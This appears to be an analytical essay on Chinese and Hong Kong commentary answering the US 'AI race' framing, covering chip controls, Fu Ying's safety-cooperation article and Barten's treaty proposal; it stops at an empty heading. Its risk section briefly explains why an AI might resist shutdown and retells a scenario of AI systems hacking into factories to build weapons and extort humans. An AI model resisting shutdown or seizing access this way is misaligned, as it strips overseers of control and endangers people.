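# How Chinese and Hong Kong opinion writers answered the American AI race narrative

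## The newspapers, the writers and the American claims they answered

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American politicians and technology executives commonly describe the two countries as being in a race. Since 2025, opinion writers in mainland China and Hong Kong have regularly published replies. Some appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. Others appeared in state-affiliated media, meaning outlets that the Chinese government or the Communist Party owns or supervises, such as the *Global Times*, *China Daily* and the Party journal *Qiushi*. The writers could respond to three American claims that are hard to reconcile: that the United States must win the race, that China must not get the most advanced chips, and that the two countries should cooperate on safety.

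### The American race framing

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side wins and the other loses. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the American fear of losing dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used that fear. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

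The American statements available to Chinese writers in 2025 were blunter. On 13 January, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published policy proposals that named chips, data, energy and talent as the keys to "a race America can and must win" (OpenAI, 2025). It estimated that global funds held $175 billion waiting to be invested in AI projects, and warned that any money the United States failed to attract would go to projects backed by China and strengthen the Communist Party's influence.

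Eight days later, on the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. The advertisement read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war," according to Albergotti (2025) in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*. It pointed readers to a letter, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, in which Wang wrote of "a new kind of technological arms race" and said that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. The letter asked for more federal spending on computing power and data, more energy, AI-ready government agencies by 2027, and regulation by sector. Scale AI stood to gain from much of this. It already sold to the Defense Department, and Transformer reports that one of its contracts, from 2022, was worth $249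 million.

Trump took up the theme on 23 July 2025 in a speech at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2025). He said that America had started the AI race and that he was there "to declare that America is going to win it" (White House, *President Trump at AI Summit*). The administration released its *AI Action Plan* the same day, introducing it with the statement that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference at the time. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said that this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it shows how quickly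 the phrase reached China.

The definition of winning the AI race changed between administrations. Under President Biden, several senior officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, might arrive soon, and that whoever built it first would hold a lasting advantage. If they were right, delaying China by a few years would matter a great deal, and restricting its access to chips was the obvious way to do so. Trump's advisers were divided on AGI. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined victory as an outcome in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling chips abroad can help the United States win.

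On whether China is running the same race, Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on putting AI to work in industry. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American rivals. The article argues a case, and its publisher's main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk, so it is not a neutral account. But readers can easily check its point about the planning documents, which give Chinese writers who deny that a race exists real evidence to cite.

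For most of this period, the Americans who called for cooperation were fewer and less influential. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a long-standing supporter of chip controls, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down.

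### Chip controls, containment and sovereignty

Export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes thousands of specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, gives the dates of the steps in these controls up to September 2025. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced the next change in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to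 block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describe two further steps that followed in 2026.

| Date | US action | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and on chip-making equipment | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | Controls on the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China, the A800 and H800 | Congressional Research Service |
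| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 more entities on the trade blacklist | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips | Congressional Research Service |
| Spring 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20; withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule | Congressional Research Service |
| Summer 2025 | Approval of H20 sales, with 15% of proceeds to go to the US government | Congressional Research Service |
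| September 2025 | 23 more Chinese entities on the blacklist | Congressional Research Service |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump's announcement that approved Chinese customers may buy the stronger H200 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licences | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance that the licence rule also covers Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad | CM Trade Law |
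| 16 November 2026 | Rule on remote access to US chips through overseas data centers | ABC News |

The controls tightened steadily until January 2025 and have since been both loosened and tightened. Chinese columnists writing in August 2025 and November 2026 therefore faced different American policies, even when they made the same complaint.

That complaint is usually about technological containment, the charge that American policy aims to hold back China's technical development, whatever reason Washington gives. American documents support part of this charge. The Congressional Research Service lists among the aims of the controls slowing China's development of competitive capabilities, including in defense and intelligence, and hindering its effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry. The open dispute is over the extent of containment and whether military danger explains the controls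 or is a cover for commercial motives.

In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese commentary site Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong, a scholar of American policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, divides that policy into three stages. The first Trump administration tried to keep American technology from particular firms, such as Huawei. Biden's officials targeted the whole process by which China could produce frontier AI, from chip design to memory. They called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies, but Cai says the range of restricted technologies kept growing. The second Trump administration has added a contest over whose systems the rest of the world will use. Cai argues that all three administrations started from the premise that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI.

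Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to build, run and regulate key technology without another country's permission. Writers often conflate it with containment, but a country can lack it without being contained. If Washington sold China every chip it wanted, the charge of containment would lose most of its force, but China would still be dependent. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025. After the United States approved the H20, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip, and in September the regulator effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The Congressional Research Service suspects that China was bargaining for better chips. China may instead have wanted to buy Chinese chips, and the public record does not show which explanation is right.

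In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare US government texts about DeepSeek with those of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, had trained on H800s, the chips Nvidia weakened to comply with the 2022 rules. American officials treated this as a gap in the controls and a reason to add more, while Xinhua's writers took it as proof that a "technology blockade" had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate.

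### What catastrophic risk means

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Researchers who take these risks seriously start from how the systems are built. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and a model can learn to score well without acquiring the aims they intended. A system that plans ahead also has a reason to resist shutdown, because being switched off would make almost any aim harder to achieve. The danger grows if AI systems take over the work of improving AI and their capabilities rise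 faster than people can check them, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. A race adds to the danger because each side fears that spending time on testing will let the other get ahead. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several Chinese scientists, among them Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University.

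The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an article calling for AI *anquan* may concern runaway systems, foreign spying, political stability or all of these. The meaning of "loss of control" also varies. In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai calls strategic loss of control the most urgent subject for talks with Washington. Cai is worried about military miscalculation, and first proposes human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Further down the same list, Cai proposes joint work on testing whether AI agents "deviate from human objectives", which is much closer to what Hinton and Bengio mean by loss of control.

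### Six outlets

| Outlet | Owner | Language and readers | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *South China Morning Post* | Alibaba Group, a private-sector technology company | English; Hong Kong and international readers | None officially |
| *Global Times* | *People's Daily* | Chinese edition for a mass readership, English edition for foreigners | A combative Party tabloid, well below its parent in rank |
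| *China Daily* | The Party's Publicity Department | English; foreign readers and diplomats | Presents official positions to the outside world |
| *Beijing Review* | China International Communications Group, a Party-supervised publisher | Weekly, chiefly English; foreign readers | Similar to *China Daily*, with less reach |
| *People's Daily* | The Party's Central Committee | Chinese, with foreign-language websites; officials and Party members | The Party's own newspaper |
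| *Qiushi* | The Party's Central Committee | Twice a month in Chinese, with an English edition; officials and theorists | The Party's leading journal of doctrine |

The *South China Morning Post* is unlike the other newspapers. It dates from 1903 and, according to its *Our Company* page, aims to lead the conversation on Hong Kong, mainland China and Asia. Alibaba announced its agreement to buy the newspaper in December 2015. Allen-Ebrahimian and Wertime discussed the deal in an exchange on ChinaFile, whose editors noted Alibaba's pledge of editorial independence and asked how the paper would cover China and its new owner's business. Snelder's *Vale South China Morning Post* was gloomier and emphasised an Alibaba executive's remark that the purchase had "very little downside". The ownership now matters for articles about AI because Alibaba develops frontier models and needs the chips that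 Washington restricts. The national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 further limits every newspaper in the city. The paper's opinion pages nonetheless carry outside contributors who disagree with one another, which is rare in the Party's own outlets.

State-affiliated articles are first-hand evidence of what their writers argued, but they are weak evidence of facts such as what an American official intended or how well a Chinese chip performs, because their editors answer to one of the parties to the dispute.

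### Who speaks in an article

An unsigned editorial gives the outlet's own view. In the *South China Morning Post*, that is the view of the newspaper's editors and nobody above them. In *People's Daily*, it is close to the view of the Party leadership. *People's Daily* also ranks its commentary, with formal editorials at the top, then articles by an anonymous "commentator", then signed opinion pieces. *Global Times* editorials fall somewhere between those of the other two papers. The *Global Times* editors work for the Party but have their own house style, and officials can disregard what they print.

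A staff writer's column primarily expresses the writer's own views. The editors chose to employ the writer, so they presumably find those views acceptable, but they may not agree with them.

Guest articles vary most in the authority they carry. In *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, Horsfall defended Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 AI safety summit. The *South China Morning Post* ran the article under the author's name with the label "Opinion", and it represents only Horsfall's view. A guest article in a Party outlet has passed a political check, so it shows at least what the editors considered permissible. The author's position can matter more than the outlet. An article in *Qiushi* carries a ministry's authority if the minister signs it, but not if a retired diplomat or a university professor does.

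News stories that quote "experts", a form the *Global Times* uses often, are the hardest to weigh. A reporter describes some American action and then quotes two or three academics, who usually agree on what is wrong with it. The editors can then say that they only reported the argument. Such quotations are decent evidence of the line the editors wanted to convey, but they don't reliably show the range of opinion among Chinese specialists.

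Four questions help in comparing such different articles. The first is which American statement the writer answers. Answering Trump's promise to win is a different task from answering Amodei's request to slow down, and some writers answer only a general impression of American hostility. The second is what danger the writer names, which may be extinction, war, unemployment, political disorder or dependence on foreign chips. The third is who or what the writer blames: Washington, a single company, both governments, or the competition itself. The fourth is what the writer wants done, and by whom. A writer who warns of human extinction and then asks only for an end to chip controls is making a different argument from one who gives the same warning and asks for joint testing of dangerous models.

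## Fu Ying's case for safety cooperation, February 2025

Fu Ying spent most of her career as a diplomat. She was China's ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, served as vice-minister of foreign affairs from 2010 to 2013, and then chaired the foreign affairs committee of the national legislature. She is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. She has left government and doesn't speak for it, but she probably knows as well as almost any Chinese writer on AI what the government is content to have said abroad.

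On 12 February 2025 the *South China Morning Post* published Fu Ying's article "Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference". Tsinghua later posted the English text under a Chinese title, *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰* (2025). The article is an edited version of remarks she had made two or three days earlier (the newspaper and her own centre give different dates) at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The Tony Blair Institute hosted the side event, and Fu shared the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and with Alondra Nelson, who had advised President Biden on AI. She was therefore speaking mainly to Western specialists, and the newspaper article brought her case to general English-language readers.

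Fu was answering a policy, which she describes as "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress", and she quotes no American politician. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but he spoke after Fu, and the published article doesn't mention him. Her position was close to her own government's. Three weeks earlier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, treats the speech as a sign of heightened official concern.

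### From two national strengths to a safety risk

The article opens with people in Paris asking Fu why China had no AI safety institute, when several other governments had set them up to test advanced models or study their risks. She answers that China has an equivalent, the AI Safety and Development Network, set up with government support. The comparison is generous, because Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found no sign that the network had its own staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Some of the network's member institutions test models, but the network mainly represents China in international discussions. They also noticed that its English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name does the reverse.

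Fu then sorts Chinese concern about AI safety into levels. The first is risk from today's applications in fields such as finance and healthcare. The second is future risk, about which she says little except that China follows the international debate and supports testing and evaluation. Her main argument, which follows, adds a third level.

Fu argues that American companies lead in what she calls the virtual world, making rapid progress in frontier research with enormous capital. China leads in the real world, where it applies AI widely and has strong manufacturing and a vast market. "If history is a guide", she says, combining these strengths would be the best path to safe and responsible AI. But she believes American restrictions have damaged the atmosphere for cooperation, and many people see no prospect of it happening. She therefore counts geopolitical interference as a safety concern,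 alongside faulty applications and dangerous future systems.

The last step matters most because anyone who accepts it must treat American technology policy, including chip controls, as an AI safety question as well as a trade or military one. Yet Fu doesn't ask Washington to lift any particular control, and she proposes no joint test, hotline or agreed limit. Singer and colleagues reprint a more specific document, which the Chinese network presented at another event in Paris. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for thresholds that would give early warning of systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence.

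Fu had used the idea of complementary strengths before, for a different purpose. In December 2019, *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (Fu, 2019) argued that American technology and China's huge user market fitted together because the market allowed faster upgrades of algorithms. If the countries stopped working together, she wrote, "general progress will pay a price". She mentioned avoiding risks, but the gains she described were mostly in progress and prosperity. When she returned to the subject after September 2025, in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she ended nearly the same sentence with "humanity will pay the price". She still recommends much the same partnership, but her reason for it has moved from prosperity towards survival.

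### Loss of control and "core interests" in the different versions

Fu discusses loss of control in one of the article's eighteen paragraphs. She recalls a discussion in Beijing in 2019 at which Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, asked how the Chinese saw AI safety. She replied that if the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity, they should be able to keep AI under control. But if countries stayed at odds and even used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". This is a warning about catastrophic risk, although Fu doesn't explain how the machines would do this. Her December 2019 article includes no such remark, and it opens by describing super-smart AI as a distant prospect.

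Other versions of Fu's Paris remarks differ from the article in ways that affect its meaning. The article says that China follows discussion of the risks of *generative AI*, which produces text and images and was already in wide use. In the fullest version, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by her centre, CISS, the same sentence is about AGI, or human-level AI. CISS's Chinese text, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), spells the term out as general artificial intelligence, so she almost certainly meant AGI. AGI also fits better because the sentence belongs to her passage on future risks. Whether through a slip or an editor's choice, the article's wording makes her look less interested in extreme risk than she was.

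The CISS record also contains a condition that the article lacks, China's call for the two countries to respect "each other's core interests and major concerns" where they disagree. In Chinese diplomacy, core interests include Taiwan, the Party's political system and the country's development. Taken strictly, the phrase would let either government hold up safety work over a dispute unrelated to AI, but it may be only a courtesy, since Chinese officials attach it to most statements about Washington. The article has only Xi Jinping's milder remark to Trump that the two countries share extensive common interests.

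CGTN's *Fu Ying says international cooperation only viable way to keep AI power* (2025), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, begins with the warning that AI could "beat humankind" if countries confront it on their own. Zhao's news story in the *South China Morning Post*, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, quotes Fu as saying that if the countries are incompatible, the probability of the machine winning "will be high". In the Chinese record, she says only that the probability would be greater. That claim is easier to defend, since nobody can say how high the probability is.

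China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025) gives points from an interview that Fu and other Chinese scholars gave to *Le Figaro* and other media on 12 February. In her answer, which is about relations with the United States and Europe, Fu objects to "politicizing and securitizing issues", says that AI should not serve hegemony, and asks for mutual respect. She doesn't mention machines escaping control, partly because the journalists had asked about diplomacy. The newspaper did cover her Paris speech, running the Xinhua report in its Hong Kong edition (China Daily, 2025).

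| Version | Dangers named | Loss of control | Terms for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article in the *South China Morning Post* (Fu) | Faulty applications, future risks, geopolitical interference, opaque models | One anecdote | None stated |
| Tsinghua record (CISS) | The same, with AGI named | The same anecdote | Respect for core interests and major concerns |
| Xinhua report (CGTN) | AI beating humankind, geopolitical interference, opaque models | Opening sentence | None stated |
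| *China Daily* interview, Fu's answer (China Daily) | Hegemony, politicised disputes, outside interference | Absent | Mutual respect |

### The exchange with Bengio on open models

Bengio had just led the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risk by 96 experts. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" document, which ran to about 400 pages in Chinese and which she hadn't finished reading. In her own article, Fu writes that the report had received much attention in China, and she quotes approvingly its line that decisions by societies and governments will determine which path AI takes.

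Fu and Bengio disagreed about open-source AI. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. OpenAI and most other leading American companies kept their models' parameters private. Fu argued that openness lets more people find flaws and fix them quickly, and said she worried more about the opacity of some large companies' models. Bengio answered that criminals could misuse a model that anyone can obtain.

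Fu and Bengio both made concessions. Fu writes that open source "carries risks", though she leaves it to Bengio to say what they are. On the panel she also said that China moves faster than the West "but it's full of problems". Bengio accepted that, from a safety point of view, it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

The two claims are compatible because publishing a model's parameters can make flaws easier to find without making them easier to contain. Outside researchers can study the model's internal workings and run as many tests as they like without asking the company. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack has the same access, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Fu's point about quick improvement comes from ordinary open-source software, where a published fix soon reaches most users. The developer of an open-weight model can also release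 a safer version, but can't recall the old one, and a criminal has no reason to update. Her argument is therefore good on detecting flaws but weak on preventing misuse, especially for the most capable models, where a single misuse could do the most harm.

Fu also says that open source fits a Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people. Commercial motives explain companies' choices about open release at least as much. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, technicians at the Chinese company Moonshot told a visitor in May 2026 that their research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported in 2026 that Beijing might introduce tiered rules for open-weight models because of their security risks, which would bring it closer to Bengio's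 position.

### Does containment make AI less safe?

Fu's conclusion assumes that American research and Chinese deployment would be safer together. She appeals to history but cites no historical example. She could have argued that Chinese hospitals, factories and banks would run into failures that a laboratory doesn't foresee, and that American researchers could use reports of those failures to build better safeguards. However, the same exchange would help both countries build stronger systems sooner, which was the advantage she stressed in 2019. The combination would be safer only if the better safeguards outweighed the risks of faster progress, and the article has no evidence or argument about that.

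Her claim that containment makes cooperation harder is better supported. Singer and colleagues give the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the network Fu was promoting. It is on the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which could discourage American institutions from working with it. Singapore, which has no such list, has worked with the academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. In September 2026 a column in the Jewish World Review reported that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

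To argue that harder talks make AI less safe, though, Fu would have to show that the missing talks would have changed how somebody builds or uses a dangerous system. Her reply to Kissinger contains the start of such an argument, since countries that use advanced AI against each other have a reason to give it more freedom and less supervision. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre, added to it in May 2026, arguing in a piece summarised by Concordia AI that race framing pulls developers' incentives away from safety, and that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Rivalry can make AI more dangerous in these ways, but the arguments concern rivalry in general rather than chip controls. Countries can race without chip controls, and the controls can slow one of them down.

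Fu's own writing also contains evidence against the strongest form of her claim. She says in the article that Chinese scientists keep in close touch with foreign colleagues and broadly agree with them on safety, and she wrote this after more than two years of chip controls. In her later essay she adds that a joint project between CISS and the Brookings Institution on AI-enabled weapons has continued since 2019. Official contact suffered more. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments held no AI dialogue for two years after May 2024, until Trump and Xi agreed to start one. Xiao argues that practical cooperation should go on alongside competition. That position is more modest than Fu's and easier to defend, since it doesn't require the rivalry to end first.

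### The American reply

The main American objection is that cooperation would narrow a lead that safety depends on. An American company a year ahead of its nearest Chinese rival can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first. If the lead is only two months, it can't, and on this view the company that gets there first may be one that cares less about safety. Technical cooperation could shrink the lead even when both sides mean well, because safety methods often make models more useful. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers worry about accidentally improving China's dual-use capabilities, which have both civilian and military uses.

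In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Tse, who runs Concordia AI, disputes one premise of this objection. Tse describes a common belief in Washington that China doesn't care about safety, so even a reckless American race is the safer option, and calls this logic flawed. Moreover, a lead protects people only if the leader uses the extra time for testing, and Vance's remark in Paris gave little reason to expect that.

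The objection is still a serious problem for Fu because she proposed joining American frontier research to Chinese industry, which would give away a great deal of know-how. Two governments can tell each other about accidents, or agree never to let AI launch nuclear weapons, without giving away much. An American official could therefore accept her warning about machines gaining the upper hand but refuse the partnership and offer something narrower.

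No American official seems to have made this reply to her in print. The most substantial published response is a paper by Singer and colleagues, which appeared four months later. They treat the article mainly as evidence that the new Chinese network had a public advocate, and highlight her challenge to Bengio. They describe the obstacles American policy creates for the network but don't examine her claim that geopolitical interference is itself a safety risk.

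## Disagreement in the South China Morning Post, 2025–2026

Fu Ying was one of many guest writers in the *South China Morning Post*. Over the next eighteen months, the newspaper also ran a proposal for a treaty between Trump and Xi, a news report about an academic who thinks China can't survive losing the AI race, an editorial celebrating new Chinese models, and a staff column that opened by describing unhappy American graduates. The writers disagreed about who is racing, what losing would mean, and whether losing is the worst thing that could happen.

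Most of the articles compared here came from news searches for commentary on the AI race, which over-represented June and July 2026. A few from 2025 are available as reposts or summaries on other websites. Because the sample is not random, it shows that a view appeared in the paper but not how common it was.

### A treaty to follow the trade talks

In May 2025 the South China Morning Post published a guest article arguing that US–China trade talks should lead to an AI safety treaty. It must have appeared around the middle of the month, because it describes large, temporary tariff cuts the two governments had agreed only days before. The author was almost certainly Otto Barten, whom London Futurists' *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* introduces as director of the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands. A user called Otto reposted the whole text on the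 Effective Altruism Forum. The same user claimed in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025) to have co-written a longer paper on the treaty, and Barten is one of that paper's three authors.

Barten argues that because the two governments stepped back from a tariff war so quickly, collaboration is realistic, and they should try it in the race towards advanced AI. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a secret training run is much harder to observe than a tariff cut. Each government can see at once whether the other has cut a tariff, and can restore its own the next day.

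Barten lists dangers including mass unemployment and help for terrorists who want biological weapons, but he says loss of control worries experts most. He takes an example from the researchers Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, in which AI systems design new weapons, gain access by hacking or persuasion to factories that could make them, and then use the weapons to extort or attack humans. Even if people keep control, Barten warns, a country that fears domination by its rival's AGI may sabotage the rival's project. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and others have compared the resulting stand-off to nuclear deterrence, and Barten thinks it could escalate into war.

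The treaty, which Xi and Trump would sign, would bar anyone from developing unsafe AI. It would restrict development only when models came close to being able to cause a global threat. Barten had made the same proposal in Time in 2024, with signatories halting potentially unsafe training within their borders once loss of control came too near. The condition addresses uncertainty about timing. Some executives expected AGI in two or three years and sceptics in ten, and both can accept a limit that has no effect until the danger is close. The treaty would bind both countries because neither wants to regulate alone and give the other an advantage.

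Barten says there is broad agreement that regulating future AI dangers is among the most important issues of the century. His evidence is a remark by Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. But three months earlier in Paris, Vance had mocked hand-wringing about safety, so the US government, one of the two that would have to sign a deal, didn't share this view.

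### How inspectors would check compliance

The newspaper article covers compliance in one short paragraph. Barten wants the existing global network of AI safety institutes to admit China and to judge whether a model is safe. Governments would use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate.

The longer paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), proposes a threshold of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. A project that crosses the threshold would face audits of the model, the developer's information security and how the developer runs the work. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

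Computing power is practical to monitor because it depends on physical chips, which come from a few suppliers and which inspectors can count and governments can withhold. Agreeing on a threshold is harder. Among the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review, the lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The reporting rule in President Biden's executive order applied from 10²⁶, which is 100,000 times the smallest of these. Any threshold also goes out of date, since better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing.

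Testing is probably the weakest step. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as an immature science because rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably and nobody can anticipate every way a system might cause harm. They quote Britain's institute as saying that its tests can't certify a system as safe. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, they may lack a decisive test until it is too late. Some of the proposals in the review put the burden on developers instead, but with tests this poor, a developer might never prove that a frontier model is safe. Barten doesn't choose between these rules in the newspaper article, so Trump and Xi could agree to its wording while intending very different treaties.

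The article also does not discuss cheating. London Futurists made this the central question of their episode with Barten, because countries would have strong commercial and military reasons to break the rules and others might not notice. Sovereignty is another obstacle, because each government would be giving an international body, with members from its main rival, the power to stop its most valuable technology project.

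Barten offers Beijing an equal say in governing computing power after a deal, in place of the hardware controls that Washington now imposes alone. Fu Ying hadn't explicitly asked for this. Chip controls are a minor point in Barten's article, but this may be the part of the proposal most likely to interest a Chinese official.

### What writers took from DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 became the reference point for later commentary, and writers drew different lessons from it. In the treaty article, Barten recalls that DeepSeek's free app took two weeks or less to pass ChatGPT as the most downloaded on Apple's US store. He takes the release as proof that Chinese firms were close behind the American leaders, and in some respects ahead, despite the restrictions on chips. Barten does not spell out how this supports a treaty, but the implied argument is that neither country will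 slow down alone if it can't count on a comfortable lead, so slowing either one would require an agreement that binds both.

DeepSeek is also an awkward example for Barten, because a company that gets more out of fewer chips can build a more capable model before it reaches a compute threshold. The inspectors would then arrive later than the treaty's drafters intended.

By July 2026 people were calling the release of the start-up Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview a "second DeepSeek moment". The South China Morning Post editorial *US aims to dominate AI but China's open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026) repeats the phrase. It treats how close China is to the US in AI as a reason for confidence and doesn't suggest negotiating over it.

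Both readings rely heavily on the R1 release, which showed that a Chinese company could come close to the leaders with weakened chips. But the release couldn't show how much closer the company would have come with better chips, and nobody can say how far the controls had failed without knowing that.

### Huang Ping's "knockout game"

In a news story on 9 July 2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, Zhou (2026) reported the views of Huang Ping, an assistant dean at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Huang is also deputy director of the Institute for International Affairs, Qianhai, and had published an article the day before on GBA Review, the institute's social media account. Huang doesn't speak for the government, and the newspaper's editors didn't endorse his views by reporting them. Zhou also chose which of his points would reach English-language readers.

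Huang warns that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security. According to the story's summary line, the loss of power could even shift leverage between Beijing and Taiwan. The knockout metaphor implies that a lag might be permanent, since a team that loses a knockout match is out of the tournament and can't recover the following week as it could in a league.

The clearest mechanism for a permanent lag in Zhou's report is commercial. Huang describes American models as costly and closed, and he wants China to back open-source AI strongly to counter their dominance of the market. Such dominance can sustain itself, because businesses that build their products on one company's model find it expensive to switch, and their fees help pay for the next model. An intelligence explosion in the leading country could also make the lag permanent. Recent history doesn't favour the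 strong form of either argument, since the Chinese progress that alarmed Alexandr Wang shows that a lag can shrink. But a lag could still become permanent later if AI systems take over much more of the research.

Huang argues that China might lose because its basic AI research and best researchers are confined to state universities and public institutes, where rigid bureaucratic performance measures stifle the disorderly creativity that breakthroughs need. He therefore wants "unconventional" changes in how China trains and funds talent. Leading technology companies in each branch of AI would take charge of training and basic research, working outside the existing systems for evaluating scientists.

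This argument has some merit, since private companies built DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. But Huang asks companies both to fund basic research and to share the results. These aims may conflict, because a firm that funds research has a commercial reason to keep the results to itself.

Huang opposes American dominance but accepts the American framing of AI as a race. Like Wang, he begins with a contest between two countries and ends by asking his own government to act. Huang wants it to give companies a leading role in research that universities now do. Both men treat second place as a national disaster, which makes any delay look dangerous.

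Chinese leaders also use competitive language, though less starkly. Wong (2025), in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, notes that Xi told a Politburo meeting in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI", though without naming the United States. Huang goes further than Xi did at that meeting, because a country can lose and regain an edge.

Zhou describes Huang's knockout game as "existential", with the position of the Chinese state at stake. She does not report AI escaping human control as a danger. Anyone who accepted Huang's argument would find it very hard to accept Barten's treaty, because China could tolerate a pause only if it were certain that American laboratories had paused too. Barten can't yet offer that certainty. Open release creates a second conflict, since safety institutes could pause a developer's work but not recall its open-weight models.

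### Adaptation and price

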